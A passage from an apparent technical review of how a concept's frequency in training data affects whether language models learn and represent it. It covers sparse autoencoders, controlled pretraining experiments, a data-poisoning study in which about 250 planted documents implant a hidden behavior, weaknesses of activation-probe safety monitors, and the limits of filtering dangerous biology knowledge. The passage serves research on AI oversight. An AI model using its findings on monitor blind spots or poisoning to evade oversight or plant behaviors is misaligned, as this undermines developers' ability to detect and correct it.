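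The correlation between exposure and onset was +0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.09. It would have been negative if more exposure led to earlier learning. Criteria with more common names had slightly later onsets in humor and creative writing (correlations of 0.13 and 0.12), but earlier ones in press releases (−0.18). For 37 criteria, Spangher and colleagues could also estimate when the name alone became enough for a model to apply the criterion, and frequency did not predict that either.

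The terms in "active voice" occur about 18 million times each on average, yet the criterion had a late onset. "Provide context and continuity" also had a late onset, although that onset is extrapolated beyond the strongest of the 14 models. "Modularize longer proofs with explicit lemmas" came much earlier than its frequency would predict. These examples come from the extremes of the distribution and do not show that models learn compact procedures earlier than vague abstractions. Spangher and colleagues tested this on all 1,270 criteria and found no difference between the two kinds.

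This null result provides little information about the frequency of the concepts themselves. "Active" and "voice" are common words that mostly appear in texts about something else, and a text can use the active voice without mentioning it. Nearly every English text does use it, so the concept is far more common than its name. Similarly, most relevant examples of "joke ends with surprise" are jokes rather than discussions of jokes. By contrast, counting how often "France" appears with "Paris" comes fairly close to counting how often the fact appears.

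The study also measures onset by model capability, not training time. A late onset means that only stronger models passed the test, and these differ from weaker ones in size and data as well as training time. The test measures behavior, so a weaker model might represent "active voice" internally and still fail to express it in an instruction. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the unpublished training data of the 14 models. The study gives good reason to distrust name counts as a measure of exposure for abstract concepts, but it does not show that exposure is irrelevant to learning them.

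### Missing directions in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders do not depend on counting names, but they can miss rare features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The autoencoders had about 1, 4 and 34 million available directions, but many never became active in a large sample of text. In the largest autoencoder, only about 12 million did.

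Templeton and colleagues then searched for directions for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active directions and had a language model describe what each responded to. A person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Common concepts almost always had a direction, but rare ones often did not. Larger autoencoders had directions for rarer concepts.

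The three autoencoders followed almost the same rule, in which the chance of finding a direction for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live directions. That threshold is a little less than once per 12 million tokens for the largest autoencoder and a little less than once per million for the smallest. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion live directions.

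The language model was the same for all three autoencoders. A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably be missing from the smallest autoencoder and present in the largest, although its representation in Claude had not changed. Templeton and colleagues found a group of directions for earthquakes in the two larger autoencoders but no counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest had directions for only about 60% of the London boroughs, while Claude could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. A direction missing from an autoencoder is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

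The finding does not show how frequency affects the language model, either. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude's own training data, so a concept that was rare for one was rare for the other. They point out that they cannot separate frequency's effect on the autoencoders from its effect on Claude. A concept without a direction of its own may also be recoverable from several other directions, like the river dolphin in the earlier example.

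Merullo and colleagues found that relations in OLMo-7B tended to have good linear maps if their pairs co-occurred 1,000 times in 2 trillion tokens, or once in 2 billion. If the autoencoder rule held at that frequency, an autoencoder would need about 2 billion live directions to have an even chance of including a concept that rare. The comparison is loose because it involves different models and a fact is not a single concept, but it suggests that a language model can encode knowledge much rarer than anything its autoencoders capture.

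To separate the two influences, one could keep the language model fixed and train a second autoencoder on text in which the rare concept is common. If that autoencoder learned a direction for the concept, the model's activations must already have contained the information, and the first autoencoder must have seen too few examples.

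## Share of the data or number of exposures: controlled pretraining experiments

Within one training run, a fact that occurs twice as often as another has twice the exposures and twice the share of the data. Observational studies of finished models therefore can't show which matters. If learning a fact takes a certain number of exposures, a model will eventually learn any fact in the data if it is trained for long enough. If it takes a certain share of the data, longer training won't help, because the amount of other text grows along with the exposures. Researchers separate the two by training models from scratch on invented facts and varying the text around them.

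### Facts alone and facts among noise

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) studied rare facts in ordinary training data by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with this count in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the study presents causal as well as correlational evidence. It estimates that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents. But in a dataset of fixed size, a fact that appears in more documents also takes up a larger share of the data, so these results don't show whether the number or the share matters.

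*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys proposed explanations for why models learn rare facts poorly. One is that a rare fact produces only occasional updates to the weights, which later updates overwrite. Another is that a model uses its limited capacity for common patterns first. More exposures might solve the first problem, but not the second.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models only on invented biographies, so no other data competed with them. They measured knowledge in bits. For example, a birth city drawn from 200 equally likely cities contains log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Models of many sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

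They then made the useful biographies one eighth of the data. The rest was junk about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the models stored up to 20 times less about them than after 100 exposures without junk. After 1,000 exposures, the models stored only 1.3 times less than that same baseline, so more exposures made up for most of the effect of a small share. When the junk instead repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did not reduce how much the models stored about the useful biographies.

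### Biographies mixed with web text

A model can always learn more from real web text, which is neither random nor repetitive. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of such text and invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, with new wording at every exposure. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact completion as correct, so random guessing scores 0.44%.

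With 320,000 biographies and a fixed mixing ratio r, small models scored near zero. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. This threshold size was larger when r was smaller.

Accuracy also jumped when they fixed the size and varied r. These are the averages over three runs for models with 70 million parameters, each trained on 32 billion tokens:

| Mixing ratio r | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
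|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

The accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters, trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to r = 0.3 and reached 80% at r = 0.4. The loss on held-out biographies also changed abruptly, so scoring only exact answers does not explain the jump.

These runs don't separate the effect of share from the effect of count, because a higher r also means more exposures in the same number of tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a 70-million-parameter model at r = 0.2 for 16 times as long, with about 3,000 exposures to each biography, but its accuracy remained near zero. In other runs, they kept the number of exposures the same and varied only the amount of web text. A biography takes up about 100 tokens, so we can calculate how far apart its occurrences were.

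| r | Total tokens | Exposures per biography | One exposure every | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 40 million tokens | 87% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 80 million tokens | 40% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 160 million tokens | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 512 billion | about 3,000 | 160 million tokens | near zero |

For these biographies, their share of the training data clearly mattered, but the number of exposures per training step did not seem to. The pattern was the same when Gu and colleagues halved or doubled the batch size.

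The number of exposures still mattered when the share was large. If a model needed a fixed number of exposures, the required training time would be proportional to 1/r. The 70-million-parameter models followed this pattern above r = 0.4, but below that the time grew much faster than 1/r. At r = 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios, and more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential fit.

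A theory in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes only the first of these two regimes. According to the theory, a model starts to learn rare knowledge once the number of training samples containing it passes a threshold. If that knowledge made up a tenth of its original share of the data, the model would then need ten times as much training to learn it, which is not what happened at r = 0.2.

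### Jumps in learning a procedure

Gu and colleagues found similar jumps for a calculation. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points, and mixed the collection with general web text. In a run at r = 0.4, the model trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems but solved 60% of randomly chosen ones, so it must have learned a procedure rather than a list of answers.

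A second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, has 10⁶⁰ possible inputs. At r = 0.5, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. Accuracy again jumped with both model size and mixing ratio.

The results suggest that thresholds are not limited to arbitrary facts. However, raising r increased both the number of worked examples and their share of the data. The controls that kept exposure equal or greatly increased it used only biographies, so it is unclear whether share or number caused the jumps in these two tasks.

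### Filling a limited capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing a model to a person filling a knapsack. If the items can be divided, the person should start with those that have the highest value per unit of volume. For a language model, volume is the information it can store, and value is the reduction in average loss. The marginal-value rule for features uses the same reasoning, but with dimensions instead of bits.

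Suppose that storing one bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. Let p be the probability that a given token of the biography data calls for this fact. In the mixture, the average saving per token is then

value of a bit spent on a fact = r p.

For web text, the usual scaling laws say that the avoidable part of the loss is L = A/M^α for a model of capacity M, where A and α are constants. The slope of this curve is αL/M, so

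value of a bit spent on web text = (1 − r) αL/M.

The model should store facts only when the first value is larger. The two are equal when

r/(1 − r) = αA/(p M^(1+α)).

When r is small, the left side is approximately r, so the critical ratio falls as M^−(1+α). The 1 in the exponent arises because each additional bit is a smaller fraction of a larger model's capacity, and the α arises because a larger model has less avoidable loss left to remove. A bit used to store a fact reduces the loss by the same amount in a model of any size.

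In a set of 320,000 biographies of 100 tokens each, each fact comes up once in 32 million tokens, so p is 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. A model with 70 million parameters holds 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. If its avoidable loss on web text is 1 bit per token and α is 0.3, one more bit of capacity reduces the web loss by 0.3/140,000,000, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token. Dividing this by p gives 0.069, or a critical ratio of 6.4%. For a model ten times larger, with an avoidable loss of 0.5, one more bit reduces the loss by 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the critical ratio is 0.34%. The trained 70-million-parameter models had a threshold between 25% and 30%. The loss and α values in this example are invented, so it illustrates the effect of model size but doesn't predict the actual threshold.

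The calculation also explains why accuracy jumps. All the biographies are equally frequent, so when storing one fact becomes worthwhile, storing the others does too. From that point, all additional capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored them all. Each person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, so the biographies of 320,000 people contain about 15 million. In the example, a model at the critical size would therefore store no biographies, while one only about 10% larger could store them all. The small models also had enough room for the biographies, which would fill only about a tenth of a 70-million-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter.

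Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data probably had a different effect because memorizing a person who hardly ever reappears does little to reduce a model's future loss. Such data would slow the learning of useful facts without taking up capacity in the long run, which fits the recovery at 1,000 exposures. Neither study tested this explanation.

### How well the explanation fits

The theory also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a single fact falls with model size M as M^−(1+α). To test this, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies unequal frequencies and mixed them with web text at r = 0.01. For each model size, they found the most common group of biographies on which accuracy was below 80%. The frequency of this group fell as M^−1.152. The loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, so the predicted exponent was −1.283. Doubling the model size therefore lowered the required frequency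 by a factor of 2.2, compared with a predicted 2.4.

Gu and colleagues also tested published models on 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure facts, and the relationship roughly followed a power law. But the points scatter widely around this trend. When they used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

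Both tests have the weakness that, in any one of these models, a less frequent fact has fewer exposures as well as a smaller share. Larger models might need fewer exposures, which would also lower the threshold.

In the main experiments, the 70-million-parameter models began to learn biographies that occurred about once in 107 to 128 million tokens. For the 410-million-parameter models, the threshold was about once in 320 to 430 million tokens. A model nearly six times larger could thus learn biographies that were about three times rarer, whereas the theory predicts nearly ten times rarer. One possible reason is that the theory assumes fully trained models, and at the threshold the larger models had been trained on each biography only 75 to 100 times.

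Forgetting could also produce a threshold. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier study that inserted new facts during training, tracked how the model forgot them, and conjectured that a model may never learn a fact below some frequency. Suppose that each exposure strengthens a memory by the same amount and that half of the total fades before the next exposure. Even after 3,000 exposures, the memory would be no more than twice as strong as after one. At four times the spacing, it would be barely stronger than after one. This would explain why longer training did not help at r = 0.2, without assuming that the model makes the best use of its capacity. The two accounts may overlap, since a model presumably forgets a fact because other text changes the same weights.

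*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) extends the capacity account to predict the loss of models trained on different mixtures, and its predictions are more accurate than those of formulas that treat model size and mixture separately. It also reports that the capacity a model devotes to mathematics and to general knowledge does not grow in proportion to the model's size. These results support the idea that different kinds of data compete for capacity, but they concern average loss on whole domains, not on single facts.

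### Fewer facts or shorter wording

If the frequency of each fact is what matters, developers can bring some facts above the threshold without increasing r, for example by discarding others. Gu and colleagues trained models with 410 million parameters at r = 0.2, using all or part of a set of 1.28 million biographies.

| Biographies kept | One exposure every | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 (25%) | 160 million tokens | 23.5% |
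| 640,000 (50%) | 320 million tokens | 37.5% |
| 720,000 (56%) | 360 million tokens | 39.8% |
| 800,000 (62.5%) | 400 million tokens | 1.2% |
| 1,280,000 (100%) | 640 million tokens | 0.4% |

The percentages appear to be shares of the full set, since they never exceed the fraction of biographies kept. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies learned roughly 94% of that quarter. A model trained on 80,000 more biographies than the best number learned almost none.

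In that first run, the model saw each biography about 200 times. Gu and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on all 1.28 million biographies, again at r = 0.2, for four times as long. That model also saw each biography about 200 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. The runs differed in how much other text, including other biographies, came between exposures to the same biography. So accuracy depends on each fact's share of the training data rather than the share of the biography dataset as a whole.

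The second remedy is to state facts in fewer words, so that each one appears more often in the same number of tokens. Near a threshold, a moderate increase in frequency can have a very large effect. Gu and colleagues tried this remedy on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people. They added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation, and kept r at 0.1. When these entries amounted to 30% of the original text, each fact occurred about three times as often, and the model learned 20 times as many facts.

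Neither remedy hurt performance on general text much more than adding the biographies already had. But a model can't learn facts that developers discard, and short entries help only with the details they contain.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) propose similar pruning in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They use the training loss to choose which data to remove, aiming to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. Talwar explained in a conference talk on this work that models store less than their capacity allows whenever the data contain more facts than fit, and that unequal frequencies make the problem worse. Real training therefore falls short of the ideal learner in the knapsack theory, which would always fill its capacity.

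### Exposures of unequal value

Some exposures teach a model far more than others. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added 2,048 invented facts to bilingual training data, with up to 1,000 exposures per fact in each language. In a model with 360 million parameters, an exposure in English or Arabic was worth on average only 0.9% as much for answering in the other language as an exposure in the language of the answer. On that estimate, 1,000 exposures in one language help the model answer in the other about as much as nine exposures in the language of the answer.

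When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that shared no tokens, exposures in one copy had no effect on learning in the other. Different tokens alone were therefore enough to prevent transfer. This means a concept that is common across many languages could still be effectively rare in each one.

In models trained on one language, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, although the facts made up a tiny fraction of the training data. This is consistent with the thresholds of Gu and colleagues. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 360-million-parameter model is trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, so a fact with 100 exposures occurs about once every 72 million tokens. That is more often than the biographies that the 70-million-parameter model failed to learn at r = 0.2. With only a few thousand facts, each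 one can be fairly frequent even if the dataset's share is tiny. Multiple-choice questions are also an easier test than exact completion.

What a model has already learned also affects how quickly it learns new facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained an existing chat model further on 800 medical terms and their code numbers. If the original model had produced the right code for a term at least once in 50 random attempts, it learned that code after 2.9 passes through the data on average, compared with 11.4 passes for the other terms. How often a term's code appeared in medical articles had a significant effect, but how often the term appeared did not.

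Timing and context also matter. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models memorize text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. In their junk experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker in front of every useful biography. With the marker, capacity after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20, although the useful data's share and number of exposures were the same. Web addresses at the start of documents might have a similar effect.

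### A near-constant number of documents

One result seems to contradict the idea that share matters. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, summarize joint work by their Oxford group, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted documents in training data to teach language models a simple hidden behavior. About 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

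According to Anthropic, 100 planted documents did not reliably implant the behavior at any model size. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of ordinary text. The behavior appeared after a similar number of planted documents each time, so the number of planted documents, rather than their share of the training data, predicted when it appeared. The comparison covers 72 training runs, with three random seeds per setting, and is fairly strong evidence for this one behavior. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviors.

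### What may reconcile the results

No study has put the planted behavior and the biographies in the same experiment, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. The most obvious explanation is that a single simple pattern takes up very little capacity, while hundreds of thousands of biographies need millions of bits. In the knapsack theory, however, the value of storing something depends on the loss saved per bit stored, so small size alone is not enough. A bit about a biography saves one bit of loss each time it is needed. A rule that took 50 bits to store and saved 500 bits each time it applied would be worth learning at a tenth of the biography's frequency.

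*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) supports part of this reasoning with a theorem in which reusable rules and individual facts share the same limited information budget. A rule can be worth storing because of everything it helps to predict, while an arbitrary fact helps to predict only itself. The theorem does not cover planted behaviors in language models.

The number of competing facts also matters because, at a fixed mixing ratio, more facts make each one rarer. The 250 documents all taught one pattern, so their small share of the data went entirely to it. In the largest model's training data, one of these documents appeared about once every billion tokens. This is rarer than the biographies that the 410-million-parameter model failed to learn, but larger models can learn rarer things. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the threshold would be about once every 20 billion tokens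 using the exponent of 1.152 that Gu and colleagues measured, or about once every 4 billion using the weaker effect of size in their main experiments. The planted pattern was frequent enough on either estimate, and also for the smallest model, whose training data contained one of the documents every 48 million tokens. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the model sizes in Gu and colleagues' main experiments, and they treat a planted document like a biography.

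The power law implies a nearly constant count under the researchers' training plan, which increased the amount of data in proportion to model size M. If the threshold frequency falls as M^−(1+α), the number of exposures at the threshold changes as M × M^−(1+α) = M^−α. With an α between 0.15 and 0.28, a model about 20 times larger would need only 1.6 to 2.3 times fewer exposures. That change is smaller than the 2.5-fold difference between 100 and 250 documents, the range within which the researchers did not locate the minimum.

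The runs with half or twice as much text need a different explanation, because the share changed while the size stayed the same. Their results make sense if the pattern was already well above the threshold. The amount of training needed would then depend on the number of exposures, as with the biographies above r = 0.4.

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) divides the loss in a similar way. In its theory, the mixture determines which skills fit into a model's capacity, and the number of times a skill appears in training determines how much error remains on it. The theory predicted the loss on different mixtures more accurately than existing formulas, with fewer adjustable parameters. But Dai and Zheng tested it on whole domains, not isolated patterns.

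However, models failed to learn to compute a slope or find a maximum below a certain mixing ratio, even though each task is a single procedure. These procedures may need more capacity than the planted behavior, or the models may have seen too few examples. Running the same tasks with a fixed number of examples and varying amounts of web text would show which explanation is right.

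## What this means for rare concepts that matter to safety

How much space a network gives a concept depends on how far the concept lowers the training loss, regardless of how much harm people could prevent by detecting it. A developer may badly want to know whether a model is deliberately failing a safety test, but the training loss doesn't reflect how important that is. If such a concept is also rare in the training data, the toy models suggest that the network may represent it poorly or not at all, which would make it hard to monitor. Developers can use the same effect to improve safety by removing dangerous knowledge from the data so that the network never learns it.

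### Which of these concepts are rare

Many concepts that matter to safety are common in text, because novels, news reports and court records are full of lies, threats and crimes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al.) reports directions in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and criminal content. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* lists directions in the paper's smallest autoencoder for plots to take over the world, planning terrorist attacks, biological weapons and the steps in building a nuclear weapon. A concept had an even chance of a direction in that autoencoder if it occurred slightly less than once per million tokens. These topics therefore probably occur about that often or more, which means several hundred thousand times in 500 billion tokens. This estimate is rough because the even-chance frequency comes from named things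 such as cities and chemical elements.

Two teams that filtered training data reported what share of documents their blocklists flagged. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), 8.42% of documents contained at least two terms from a blocklist based on papers about potentially dangerous biology. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a blocklist for text about AI and for negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings flagged 9.30% of documents.

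Both lists were deliberately broad, so these figures are closer to upper limits than to counts of a concept. O'Brien and colleagues ran a trained classifier over the flagged documents in the last part of their data, and it cleared nearly half of them. The most common triggers on Tice and colleagues' list included "machine learning" and "neural networks", and the list also matched a podcast in which a guest speculated about war with another human-like species.

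Specialized knowledge about weapons is much rarer than general discussion of them. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 research documents on weapons-related biology, totaling about 150 million tokens. If each document appeared once in a dataset of 500 billion tokens, the collection would make up 0.03% of the dataset, and a detail found in only one paper would occur once.

Nobody seems to have counted how often text describes an AI system sabotaging its own evaluation. Most such text is probably recent research and commentary, plus some science fiction. A monitor would need a narrower concept that is active when the model itself is sabotaging a test, not when a text discusses sabotage. Text written by people contains almost no examples of a model carrying out such sabotage. A model might still compose the concept from more common ones, such as "test", "deliberate failure" and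 "AI system", without having a separate direction for it.

### Why interference matters more for rare concepts

A rare concept is absent from nearly every input, so even a low rate of false readouts produces far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of every million inputs, always at strength 1, and 50 other features are active on each input. With typical overlaps between directions, the noise formula of Guo and colleagues gives the concept's readout a noise standard deviation of 0.43 at a width of 360.

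Limiting false alarms to one in a thousand inputs requires a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above zero, or 1.33. That is higher than the concept's strength, so only about 22% of its occurrences exceed the threshold.

| Width | Noise | AUC | Found with about 1,000 false alarms | Found with about 1 false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.997 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
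| 4,000 | 0.13 | almost 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

AUC, the usual metric for probes, is the chance that a probe scores a random input with the concept higher than a random input without it. It doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so a probe with an AUC of 0.997 can still be nearly useless for flagging something that occurs once in 100,000 inputs.

Guo and colleagues also found that a rarer feature has less space than a common one in the same layer, so its noise should be above the typical value. But a probe can use a direction other than the concept's own, either by tilting away from features that interfere or by combining the directions of several related features. The calculation also treats interference as random, whereas real probes often give false alarms on inputs that resemble the concept.

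### False alarms in practice

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from one collection of real chats. If ten requests in a million are harmful and a monitor flags half of them at this threshold, it produces five correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. On a second collection of harmless messages, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%, which would mean up to 36,000 false alarms per million requests. Bringing the rate back to 1% there required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the first collection.

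The probe's error rate can also change when developers update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends remeasuring the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, which requires no new labels. The prompts must come from the same population as those used to set the threshold. Correcting the false-alarm rate this way does not restore the share of harmful cases that the probe finds. Measuring that share requires real examples of the concept, which are hard to collect if the concept is rare.

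*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes a cascade, in which a probe checks every interaction and passes uncertain cases to a language model that uses much more compute. In the example above, the language model would have to check about 1% of the traffic. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain alongside the five real cases. A cascade can therefore make a high false-alarm rate manageable, but it can't recover the cases that the probe missed.

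### Tests of probes

In the same study, adding samples from the setting where the probes would be used greatly improved probes that had been trained only on artificial conversations. They then outperformed a prompted language model with 70 billion parameters. The artificial data still helped alongside 256 real samples. Real examples of rare concepts are hard to collect. If a concept occurs once in 100,000 interactions, collecting 128 positive examples would take about 13 million interactions.

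The probes in that study were also wrongly triggered by certain words in low-stakes conversations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes for harmful requests. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly outperformed a classifier that used only the words. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

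A probe may also respond to something other than the intended concept. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that, at the threshold of 1%, a linear probe caught refused requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones. A monitor adds the most protection when the model doesn't refuse, so the probe did worse on the requests where it was needed more. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) likewise finds that monitors that detect harm from activations do no better than the model's own behavior at the same false-alarm rate.

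These results concern harmful requests and high-stakes conversations, which are fairly common concepts. Detection was difficult even for these, so poor detection of a rare concept would not by itself be evidence of superposition. To test the interference argument, researchers would have to compare concepts that differ in frequency but are equally easy to confuse with other concepts.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders

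A direction from a sparse autoencoder could detect a concept better than an ordinary probe, particularly when labeled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes trained on an autoencoder's activations with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

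To avoid choosing winners after the fact, they imitated an engineer who tries every method on a validation set and keeps the best one. They then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of data, the engineer chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The conclusion was the same for training sets as small as two examples and for imbalanced data with as few as 5% positives. But 5% is 5,000 times more common than one in 100,000, so these tests provide little evidence about very rare concepts.

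*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared autoencoder directions with full activations as inputs for detecting lies by Gemma-2-27B. The autoencoder directions scored the same or slightly lower on most datasets. The main exception was a setting that put the model under pressure related to harm, where the autoencoder seemed to help some probes separate deception from other safety-related signals.

General autoencoders may do poorly because they lack directions for the relevant rare concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, kept the language model fixed and trained an existing autoencoder further on text from one specialized field. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of example text to find 13.9 million tokens of related passages in a general web collection. The specialized autoencoder covered many more of the rare physics words than one trained further on the whole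 collection, and they found the same for toxic text. Since the language model had not changed, the general autoencoder must have missed information that was already in the activations. Their measure is indirect, however, because it counts a word as covered if at least one learned direction strongly promotes that word as the next token.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried to make rare concepts count for more in the autoencoder's training without adding examples of them. They replaced the average loss with a tilted loss,

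L(t) = (1/t) log(average of exp(t × Lᵢ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on input i, and a larger t gives more weight to the inputs with the highest losses. Suppose that nine inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. Under the ordinary average, the last input gets 10% of the weight in an update. With t = 2, it gets 86%. The resulting autoencoder detected more concepts, especially rare ones, but gave less precise control over each.

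A larger general autoencoder does not reliably keep the directions of a smaller one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for 22 safety-related directions from Claude's smallest autoencoder among those published for the largest, and found counterparts for only 7. A commenter replied that the published list was probably incomplete. Another recommended training an autoencoder on many texts that contain the desired concept, which is close to what Muhamed and colleagues did.

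The post also warns against naming a direction after the texts that activate it most strongly. By Anthropic's own ratings, a typical text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction is unrelated to the bridge. The post argues that a "code error" direction would therefore make a poor alarm, because a low threshold would give too many false alarms and a high one would miss real errors. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) adds that examining the texts that activate a direction cannot reveal which relevant texts fail to activate it. A direction labeled "harmful requests" might respond to only some harmful requests, and researchers have to test for this separately.

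Even a perfect detector of a concept may not detect the corresponding behavior. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Many of the directions they found respond both to examples of a concept and to discussion of it, so a "deception" direction could be active while Claude summarizes a spy novel.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the data

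If rarity can keep a network from learning something, developers can try to make dangerous knowledge rare in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first searched every document for terms related to dangerous biology. The stronger version of their filter removed any document with at least two such terms. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

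O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four answers, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, well above the 25% expected by chance. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the four options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, with no clear loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

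They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training each one for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, but the filtered models still performed poorly. Earlier safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, disrupts a model's activations on dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but did not bring back the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

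This result fits the view that later training can easily uncover knowledge a network already has but needs many examples to create it. But the attack made only two passes through the documents, whereas models in the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues needed at least 75 exposures to each fact, even when the facts made up a large share of the data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can train for 100 steps can probably train for more than 10,000. They think good training material may be harder to obtain, since the collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make.

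A filter that works for one model may also be too weak for a larger one. Suppose a fact occurs 5,000 times in 500 billion tokens and a filter removes 99% of the occurrences. The remaining 50 amount to one every 10 billion tokens. If the results of Gu and colleagues extend this far, that is at or below the threshold frequency for a model with 6.9 billion parameters to learn the fact. By the same estimates, a model ten times larger could learn facts 5 to 14 times rarer. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size and list the effect of scale as a question for future work.

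Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt. They also found that mixing false biology into the training data didn't improve on filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because the models learned to guess better from text that resembled biology.

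### Why filtering may work less well for skills

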